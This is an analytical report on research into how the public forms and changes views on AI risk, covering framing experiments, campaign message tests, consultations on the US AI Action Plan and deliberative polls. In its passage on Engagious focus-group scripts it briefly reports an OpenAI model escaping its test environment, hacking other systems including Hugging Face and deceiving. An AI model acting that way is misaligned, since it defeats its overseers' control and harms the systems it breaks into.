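The petitions were real, so the researchers could compare what people said with what they did. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on the petition website. Some of the gap may be due to the survey's design, because the link didn't appear until the final screen. Even so, a change of three points in stated willingness is a poor guide to how many more or fewer people would act.

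Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, studied a narrower subject in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. One text stated that AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% when combined with other measures. Another stated that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Each text came in two versions, one citing a scientific source and the other a news article. The control group read nothing.

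Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

The negative text also lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on humanity, by 10.5 points, and made them expect to use chatbots less. The positive text changed neither. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the texts' different subjects could explain this result, since the negative text was about AI in general and mentioned ChatGPT, while the positive one was about energy-saving technology in buildings. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that bad news about AI affects people's wider opinions more than good news does.

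Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies rose by 5.4 points after the negative text, on a scale of the same length. The researchers had preregistered the direction they expected, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in that direction. The result was statistically significant on this test (p = 0.027), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

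### Beliefs change more than policy views

The experiments used different scales, so the next table shows each effect as a percentage of its scale's range. For a yes-or-no question, this equals the change in percentage points.

| Text | Effect on the belief closest to the text | Effect on a more distant outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Existential headlines (Hoes and Gilardi, February) | AI can cause existential risks: +7% | AI can cause immediate risks: +4.5% |
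| Negative environmental text (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI is good for the environment: −15% | Support for stricter environmental rules: +3% |
| Positive environmental text (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI is good for the environment: +10% | Support for stricter environmental rules: −2% (not significant) |
| Pessimistic statement (Battiston and colleagues) | Mentioned job losses: +12% | Willing to sign a petition: no significant change |

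In each experiment, the effect is largest on the belief the text is about. Reading that AI could use as much electricity as Ireland mostly changes people's views about AI and electricity. To support regulation as a result, they also need to believe that regulation would work and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, which the text doesn't cover.

The positive environmental text raised support for government subsidies by 15.4 points, or 8% of the scale. This looks like an exception, but it supports the same explanation because the subsidies were for AI-enabled heating and cooling, the kind of building technology the text had just praised.

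Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Those who read about the environment had to report the text's conclusion about AI, and some may have repeated it when asked for their own. This would inflate the effect on the belief most closely related to the text more than the effect on policy views.

### How long the effects last

Most of these measurements took place within minutes of reading. Participants in the three-country experiment had to answer questions about the politician's statement correctly before they could continue. People pay much less attention to most news they see, so a single article may have less effect in ordinary life.

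The effects may also fade. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups, but this follow-up could easily have missed small effects. If all the groups shrank in proportion, the margin of error for comparing one of them with the control group was about five percentage points. The optimistic statement's original effect of 2.6 points would have been undetectable even if it hadn't faded. The pessimistic statement's larger effect would probably have shown up if it had lasted in full, but not if it had halved.

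Research on other subjects gives somewhat more reason to expect framing effects to last. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) reviewed studies that questioned people more than once and found that most of these studies reported effects lasting beyond the first exposure. But how long the effects lasted depended heavily on whether people also encountered competing frames. Participants in the three-country experiment had plenty of opportunity to encounter them. Between the two surveys, about 40% read at least one article or blog post about automation or AI. Donald Trump also won the American election and Germany's government collapsed during that time, which could have changed people's views of government intervention in general.

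The balanced statement gives a rough idea of what happens when people hear both sides. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, which is closer to the pessimistic statement's effect (+6.7) than to the optimistic one's (−2.6), so its pessimistic part seems to have outweighed its optimistic part. However, hearing one politician admit uncertainty is different from hearing two rivals attack each other's claims.

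One-off experiments can also underestimate the influence of the news, because people see similar stories again and again. Lecheler and Keer, who study political communication, describe criticism of framing experiments for neglecting this accumulation. Suppose that one set of headlines raises a rating by 0.28 points, as in Hoes and Gilardi's February experiment, and that half of whatever effect is present disappears each week. After four weeks, a single reading leaves an effect of less than 0.02 points. But if someone reads similar headlines every week, and each reading adds the same amount, the effect just after each one approaches

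0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.56 points.

The lasting effect could therefore be almost zero or twice as large as the experiment measured. To find out which is closer, researchers would have to show people headlines repeatedly over several months, include competing messages, and survey the participants again well after the last message.

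## Tests of arguments and campaign messages

A test of a campaign message can measure whether people believe its conclusion, how much it worries them, or whether they act on it. A message that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another.

### Ten arguments for AI risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the results of its 2024 poll of about 570 Americans, which had four informal rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten texts were arguments that AI is an existential risk, and the eleventh was a control.

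The average stated probability of extinction was 24%, but the median was 11%, because a minority gave very high answers. Even 11% may overstate what people believe. One reader of the results commented that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected an 11% chance of extinction.

In the largest round, 20% of participants raised their estimate after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If 500 people split in those proportions, about 100 moved up and 75 moved down, a gap that would appear about 7% of the time if people were equally likely to move either way. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points.

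Some of the changes in participants' answers probably came from the answer format rather than the arguments. Participants typed a number, moved a slider or chose a button that showed a range. Those with a slider changed their answers more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those with buttons gave much lower probabilities before reading anything. Two of the buttons were "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. The 11% median therefore depends partly on how many people got each format.

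When AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument, the result reversed, with 21 people lowering their estimate, 7 raising it and 12 leaving it unchanged. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the sample was small, at 40 people, and AI Impacts compared different rounds instead of assigning the counterarguments at random.

The reversal matters to anyone writing a balanced text. Participants read the argument first and the objections last, with no reply to them. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each objection, which might cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection or might reverse the result again. If what people read last has that much influence, two texts with the same content in a different order could move readers in opposite directions.

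The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising participants' estimates, though campaigners use it often. This may be because its wording gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, so a participant who started at 11% and trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as people using AI to build catastrophic weapons. Arguments about AI as a rival species or an agent with its own goals ranked lower. This fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people feared humans misusing AI than AI acting by itself. However, only about 45 people read each argument, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

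### An argument about music

AI Impacts included a control text arguing that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It was among the least effective at raising risk estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts.

These participants weren't necessarily being foolish. "AI will produce a lot of music" is a convincing claim, and someone could rate it highly without thinking that it has any bearing on human survival. Others may have been polite, or paid little attention. Whatever the reason, a high rating doesn't show that readers saw a connection between the argument and its conclusion. A test needs an irrelevant text for comparison, much as a drug trial needs a placebo:

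effect of an argument = average change after reading it − average change after reading the irrelevant text

The average rise of 1.3 points is the change before any such subtraction, so the arguments' own contribution could be smaller.

The same problem affects studies that ask people whether a text changed their minds. In a pilot study by Wilson, posted on a forum for effective altruists, 52% of participants said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% reported a similar increase in support for federal regulation. In the AI Impacts polls, where participants gave an estimate before and after reading, only 20% raised their estimate. The texts differed, but it is also easier to say that an article was worrying than to revise a number. People asked how much a text changed their views may just be reporting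 that they agree with it.

### A talk at Harvard and a debate in Toronto

People who attend a live event hear much more than a paragraph. At the Harvard event mentioned earlier, held in March 2026, the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study of the event.

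The rise in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, participants chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could only move in large steps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Chance is still very unlikely to explain why so many more people moved up than down.

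Newcomers changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 participants who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers may have been hearing arguments that the others had already taken into account. But participants reported their familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just heard many new arguments might have concluded that they hadn't known much before.

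The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend an evening talk with that title are presumably willing to be persuaded by it. The matched results include only about half of the roughly 180 attendees.

The Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 gave both sides equal time. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Among the audience, who had chosen to attend, agreement that it poses such a threat fell from 67% before the debate to about 63% after. At least one attendee couldn't load the final voting page, so the people who voted at the end may not have been typical of those who voted at the start.

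Even a perfect count wouldn't show that LeCun and Mitchell argued better. When most of the audience starts on one side, that side has more people to lose. If one in ten people on each side had switched,

new support = 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 63.6%.

Equal persuasion on both sides would therefore have produced almost exactly the observed fall. The Toronto and Harvard events had different speakers, audiences and questions, and took place in different years, so the presence of real opponents may not explain their different results, although the effect of counterarguments in the AI Impacts polls points to that explanation.

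### Jobs, children and extinction

Groups that want stronger rules for AI have tested which messages might get the public involved. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

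Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high rating. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

The jobs theme scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

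Trippenbach and colleagues had respondents pick the most and least compelling messages, so the scores only compare the 18 messages with one another. Some must score below zero even if all 18 would move people to act. The scores are useful to a campaigner with room for only one message, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public. Testing whether a warning about extinction is better than saying nothing would have required a group that saw no message. The researchers also present the test as a measure of what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only judged which messages were compelling.

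With three messages per theme, a single bad one can also lower the average. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore." Without it, the theme's score would have been about zero instead of clearly negative.

The paper offers three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The survey didn't test any of these. The first is the least convincing, because Trippenbach and colleagues also report intense public interest in news of teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Those stories are also about death, but parents can imagine them happening at home, which fits the third reason much better.

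*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, describes a trial that came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scale is probably relative, since the top harm scored exactly 100, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

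More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show that those who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but angry participants may have been more politically active to begin with.

Extinction came last in both studies, but the results for jobs differed. The American survey did not include an environmental theme, so its top message was never compared with the one that did best in the British study. The studies also measured different outcomes, and focus groups in the American study suggest why that could matter. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone with these views could find a message about jobs the most compelling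 and still see no reason to sign anything.

Advocates of AI seem to face a similar problem. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a consultancy's guide to "winning the AI argument" in the UK, reports a randomised test with 2,004 adults. Promises of shorter National Health Service waiting times were more persuasive than dramatic visions of how AI could transform society. People may distrust sweeping claims about AI, whether about paradise or extinction.

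### From present problems to future ones

In summer 2026, the research firm Engagious looked for a way to connect everyday harms with catastrophic ones. It held two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment as they listen to a script.

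Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four steps:

1. Current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception.
3. Future problems, from people using AI to cause a catastrophe to AI threatening humans by itself.
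4. Specific rules, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch".

In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face incident, which most participants hadn't heard of. Engagious saw a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer dismissed the future problems as fearmongering.

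Citing a real event is a sensible answer to people who think the danger is science fiction, but Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It acknowledged that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced "AI is making people dumber", which users didn't believe about themselves, with "AI is dehumanizing". The firm didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it doesn't give the size of the groups or name a client. Starting with current problems is also less well supported than the recommendation suggests. Engagious had already planned to use that order, and it describes no group that heard about the future first.

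In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" but more receptive to specific measures. If these results hold in larger samples, a campaign for incident reporting may not need to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The tests measured quite different things:

| Test | Who ran or commissioned it | What it measured |
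|---|---|---|
| Ten arguments and a control, 2024 | AI Impacts, initially out of curiosity | Belief, and how compelling a text seemed |
| Harvard talk, March 2026 | The speaker and the moderator | Belief, confidence, and whether the risk should be a global priority |
| 18 messages, October 2025 | Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, the organisations behind the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages seemed most and least compelling |
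| British trial, March 2026 | Social Change Lab | Willingness to act, and signatures on a petition |
| Dial tests, July–August 2026 | Engagious, for an unnamed client or on its own account | Reactions while listening, and comments in a group |

Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who are concerned about AI and the few who do anything about it, and promises evidence that AI safety campaigners can use. The lab therefore had an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious reason to favor a particular one.

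### Do preferences predict action?

Research on climate change suggests that people may not know what would motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field trial with 350,000 people on Facebook. People said that a gentle, polite message would motivate them, but urgent messages that told people what to do got a better response, as did pictures of floods. Clicking on an advertisement is a small act, but it is actual behavior rather than a prediction. If the same is true of AI, the messages that Americans chose as most compelling may not be the ones that would get them to act.

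Strong emotions don't guarantee action either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested letters about climate change written as if from people living in 2050. The letters increased readers' empathy with those people, but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to charity. A letter from the reader's own future child did no better than one from a stranger. This suggests that campaigns may not gain support just by mentioning children, although a child in 2050 is much more remote than a teenager using a chatbot today.

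### The case for leading with everyday harms

Campaigners disagree about how to use this evidence. The essay on LessWrong argues that warnings of extinction are the wrong way to build public pressure. It says companies can win quiet disputes over technical rules with money and lobbyists, but politicians pay attention when an issue could lose them votes. Creating that pressure takes large numbers of people, and the essay argues that more people will act on harms that affect their own lives.

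The essay compares two events from early 2026. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest yet, in London. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was abandoned. This isn't a fair comparison of the two messages, because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, and the residents had a specific project to stop and a realistic chance of stopping it. But that second difference may be part of the essay's point, since local harms give people a goal they can achieve.

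Narrow campaigns can also lead to broad laws. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful content that Instagram had shown her. Public attention moved from the content to the design of the platforms, and the UK's Online Safety Act covered much more than the original complaint. The essay suggests that rules prompted by everyday harms from AI could similarly create systems for testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which would also help with catastrophic risks. It calls this its "least proven claim". A ban on a local data centre, for example, might protect the town's water supply but do nothing to make AI controllable.

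People who join a campaign because of everyday harms may not come to worry about extinction. One PauseAI organiser shared the organisation's material with a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists who opposed generative AI, and got no response. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, but that doesn't show that concern about present harms leads people to worry about extinction. An experiment could test this by giving people the same two messages, one about everyday harms and one about extinction, in random order.

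### The case for stating the extinction risk plainly

MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), by Soares, argues that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so. He writes that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems embarrassed by the idea teaches them to treat it as embarrassing. His advice is about content, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

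Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024. By his account, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose stronger rules. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares concluded that the message had been too weak. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described regulation as helping China or established companies. Soares thinks a modest reporting rule gave them little reason to believe that lives were at stake, because people who expected everyone to die would not propose annual paperwork.

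Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. He offers the reception of his book as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also recalls a dinner at which the guests were only willing to mention that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official they were talking to replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

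This is evidence about a small and selected group of people. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom the authors contacted declined to comment on the book. Praise from a retired general or an economist is also little evidence of what would make a nurse write to her senator. But we can't infer what persuades officials from tests of public messages either. Even the essay that opposes leading with extinction credits ControlAI, a campaign group, with winning the support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians with that argument. Campaigners could reasonably state the extinction risk to legislators and talk to the public about other harms, as long as they don't deny to one audience what they tell the other.

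The public's reaction may also have changed since these tests, which all took place before the warnings of September 2026. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard talk of the danger at that time as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment, and that Americans were already growing more negative about AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres. A message that seemed abstract in October 2025 may seem less so to someone who has since watched AI researchers resign over the danger, but a new test would be needed to find out.

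Some critics worry that warnings about extinction could lead a few listeners to violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack by a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. It suggests that such an attack may have been a foreseeable result of the way a technical community raised the alarm about extinction. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One man's crime can't show how the warning affects people in general, and a violent reaction doesn't make a warning false. But the attack is a reason for campaigners to pair the warning with lawful things to do.

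### Effective messages and honest ones

A false message can still do well in a message test. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats. The survey showed respondents a political advertisement claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then measured whether it moved them towards Democratic candidates. ITIF objects that no credible research supports the figure. If the advertisement worked, that would show only that an alarming number can win votes.

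ITIF also accuses the firm of leading with the 69% of respondents who thought a superintelligent AI would be harmful and playing down its most balanced finding, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. ITIF calls only the second result "actual public sentiment". But a person can be optimistic about AI in general and still think superintelligence would be harmful, so leaving out either result would mislead.

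A true story can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present-day harm because people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). They acknowledge that a single widely reported suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are, but think these stories are still useful for raising the salience of AI. Campaigners who follow this advice rely on a known error in people's reasoning. They could reduce the problem by saying how common the harm is, or that nobody knows, though the story might then have less effect.

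Someone who mainly fears extinction can honestly campaign on jobs if they also care about jobs and the policy would help workers. It becomes deceptive if they promise that a policy will protect workers while expecting it to do nothing for employment. Voters who found out would have good reason to distrust their later warnings.

### Informing without persuading

A third approach aims to give people what they need to make their own decisions, rather than to increase or reduce their concern. Baruch Fischhoff, Granger Morgan and colleagues developed this approach, known as the mental-models school of risk communication. Researchers first map what experts know about what causes a risk and how to control it. They then interview lay people with open questions, and use a larger survey to find out how common the beliefs from the interviews are. Finally, they write material that addresses the gaps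 and errors most likely to affect people's decisions, and test whether readers understand it.

Radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, is one example. Interviews found that some people believed radon would contaminate a house permanently, as long-lived nuclear waste would. Anyone who believes that has little reason to test for it. A more frightening leaflet could have made things worse, but explaining that radon decays quickly and that ventilation helps would remove this reason not to test.

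The approach suits public bodies better than campaign groups. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed research on the subject for the European Food Safety Authority. Its advice is mainly for public bodies with regulatory roles, because economic interests or advocacy may influence what other organisations tell the public. Even public bodies aren't entirely neutral, since under the European law behind the review they are supposed to both foster public understanding of how they analyse risks and "enhance confidence" in the outcome.

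AI risk is harder to explain than radon risk because experts disagree about how it works. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, would draw very different diagrams of how an AI system could escape control and what would stop it. A communicator could show where they disagree, but would still have to decide how much space to give each view and which to put last. In the AI Impacts polls, those choices alone may have turned a rise in concern into a fall.

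The mental-models approach counts a communication as successful if people understand the evidence, even if they don't become more worried. For example, someone might not worry about an AI takeover because their phone's assistant can't set a timer. A campaigner would look for a message that makes them more worried. A mental-models researcher would first find out whether they believe that all AI works like their phone, or that progress has stopped. The researcher would then give them evidence on that point, including what remains uncertain, and check whether they understood it.

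## Public consultations and deliberative forums

Besides commissioning a poll, a government or company that wants to hear from the public on AI can hold a written consultation, which anyone may answer, or recruit a random sample of citizens to discuss the subject before giving their views. A poll of voters reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) suggests that Americans want some such channel. Half of the voters also said that AI is moving too fast.

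### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to write a plan for American leadership in AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments from 6 February to 15 March and received 10,068. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank IFP, individuals sent 9,313 of the comments (93%). About 40% of these individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. Over 90% of the individual comments were negative, extremely short and, in IFP's judgement, not substantive.

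Around 95% of the individual comments were about AI and copyright, and many discussed the effects on artists, but people in the open-ended surveys mostly mentioned jobs, misinformation, the decline of human abilities and loss of control. The comments are a poor guide to what worries Americans in general, but they show who had a reason to write. An illustrator who believes that a company trained its AI on her drawings has a specific complaint and can ask for a remedy, while someone with a vague fear that AI will get out of hand may not know what to ask for.

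Organisations covered a much wider range of subjects. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 of their submissions. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure such as power lines and data centres, 721 concerned security, and 605 concerned ways of gathering evidence about AI's risks, including compulsory testing and incident reports. The companies that build the most advanced AI concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and international engagement, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

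The White House published its plan in July 2025. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with the comments, including those from 755 organisations.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Protect copyright when companies train AI | Nearly all the individuals and many organisations | Gave no guidance |
| Pass a national privacy law | Many organisations | Left it out |
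| Put guardrails on high-risk uses | Many organisations | Set none, beyond some work for NIST, the federal standards agency |
| Invest in AI education and retraining | Many organisations | Included it |
| Expand data centres and the power grid | Many organisations | Included it, and went further on permits |
| Act against "woke AI" | A few organisations | Made it a top priority |

The plan gave organisations much more of what they wanted than it gave individuals, but this doesn't show that organisations had more influence. The administration had promised to enhance American "dominance" in AI before it asked for comments, and would probably have supported data centres anyway. The omissions also don't prove that officials ignored the comments. A privacy law would need Congress, and the plan didn't cover legislation. Trump did discuss copyright in his speech announcing the plan, and argued that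 enforcement shouldn't be so strict that it inhibits innovation.

The consultation didn't oblige officials to follow the majority of commenters. But about 9,000 people raised the same subject, and officials didn't explain in the plan why they had set the request aside.

### What counts as a substantive comment

Analysts of the same comments disagree widely about how many are substantive. IFP's figures imply that at least 8,300 individual comments weren't. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to filter out comments without meaningful policy input, which removed only 485 of the 10,068. One of the discarded comments called AI a "huckster scam" with no place in America's future. A researcher interested in lay reasoning would want to keep that comment because it expresses an opinion about AI, even though it doesn't propose a policy.

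Carvão and colleagues call the comments a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", which they can't be when the commenters chose themselves and nearly all the individuals wrote about one subject. The paper's close reading also covers 45 organisations and no individuals. It is more useful as a map of organised interests. Technology companies mostly asked for light regulation and support for American leadership, and Anthropic was a notable exception to their general silence on safety. Universities and advocacy groups put more emphasis on trust, civil liberties and preventing harm. (The paper's "civil society" category also includes PepsiCo and JP Morgan Chase.)

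*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what evidence commenters give to American regulators. The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI, all of which had led to some government response. They then removed attached documents shorter than two pages, because earlier research had found such documents unlikely to be substantive. This rule alone removed 10,452 comments, 8,327 (80%) of them from individuals. The other 2,125 were typically about a paragraph long. The researchers also removed supplementary material, files without readable text and duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.

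Many of the dropped comments were probably the short ones about copyright, since some of the data came from the federal office that published the Action Plan submissions. Dropping short comments is sensible in a study of citations, because they seldom contain any. But a regulator who did the same to save time would hear from very few ordinary people. A four-sentence comment from someone whose commissions stopped after clients began using AI is evidence about the effects of AI, even without a citation. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that commenters also use personal stories and moral arguments.

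Among the longer comments, businesses cited less evidence than other groups once the researchers adjusted for length. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. This is evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical information in their public comments. It offers little evidence about what companies achieve through lobbying or by funding research, and Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion to comments. Citation counts also don't measure the quality of the cited work. The research cited in the comments was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which haven't yet been peer reviewed.

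### Whether governments answer

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how governments in three countries publicised their consultations, who replied and whether officials showed that they had used the replies.

| Country | Subject | Comments | Who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Responsible AI | 510, of which the government published 447 | Individuals sent 36% of the published comments |
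| Colombia | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable use of AI | 73 | 57.5% came from academia |
| United States | AI models whose inner workings ("weights") anyone can download | 326 | Individuals sent 74% |

The consultations drew roughly one comment for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians and one million Americans. Aaronson and Moreno blame the governments for not publicising the consultations widely or giving people enough information to reply. Australia did more than the other two, with a virtual town hall for 345 people and several smaller meetings, though it didn't release details of who attended.

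Self-selection is a bigger problem than the low number of respondents. A random sample of 510 Australians would be enough to estimate national opinion to within about four percentage points, while 50,000 comments from people who already follow AI policy could still misrepresent it. Wider publicity would bring in more respondents, but they would still be self-selected.

Aaronson and Moreno also found no real dialogue between officials and commenters, and they conclude that policymakers in all three countries weren't listening. Officials may have read every comment and had good reasons for rejecting most of them, but people who never receive an explanation can't tell whether they were ignored. The paper recommends that governments respond to what people say, hold regular online town halls and make sure underrepresented groups take part.

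A published reply doesn't guarantee that a comment had any influence either. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 American federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it didn't change the binding text of the rule. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their decisions in court. Even so, when an agency has to explain in writing why it rejected an argument, the public can dispute its reasons.

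### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider a subject properly. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the main steps:

1. Organisers draw a random, representative sample of citizens and survey their views on specific proposals.
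2. Participants read briefing material that the organisers have had checked for accuracy and balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. The organisers survey them again.

Many deliberative polls also survey a control group that doesn't take part in the discussions, to allow for the effect of news events. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group. Deliberation would then account for about 7 of the 12 points. The comparison can't separate the effects of the briefing, the discussion and the experts, because participants were exposed to all three.

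People who deliberate don't necessarily move towards one side. In the four American deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that opinion change after deliberation is related to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments, which gives some reassurance that people don't simply follow the most confident speaker.

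Deliberation may be particularly useful for a subject like AI, which few people rank among their main concerns, because people who have rarely thought about a question have more to learn from discussing it. The research centre J-PAL describes an evaluation of a deliberative poll on airport expansion and the sharing of public revenue. The discussions changed people's attitudes and made their preferences more consistent, especially on the less salient issue.

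### Colorado's AI law and AI agents

In October 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on proposals in Colorado's law on AI and consumers. The law covers systems that make predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes samples of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop these systems and organisations that use them. The lab's summary doesn't report which opinions changed or why.

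Colorado was still reconsidering the law months later. *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026), a March report by the local radio station KUNC, describes a working group's proposal to tell consumers clearly when AI plays a part in an important decision about them, and to divide liability between a system's developers and users according to their part in what went wrong. Participants in the deliberative poll had discussed similar subjects, but any revision of the law would have to address those subjects, so the overlap isn't evidence that the participants influenced the proposal.

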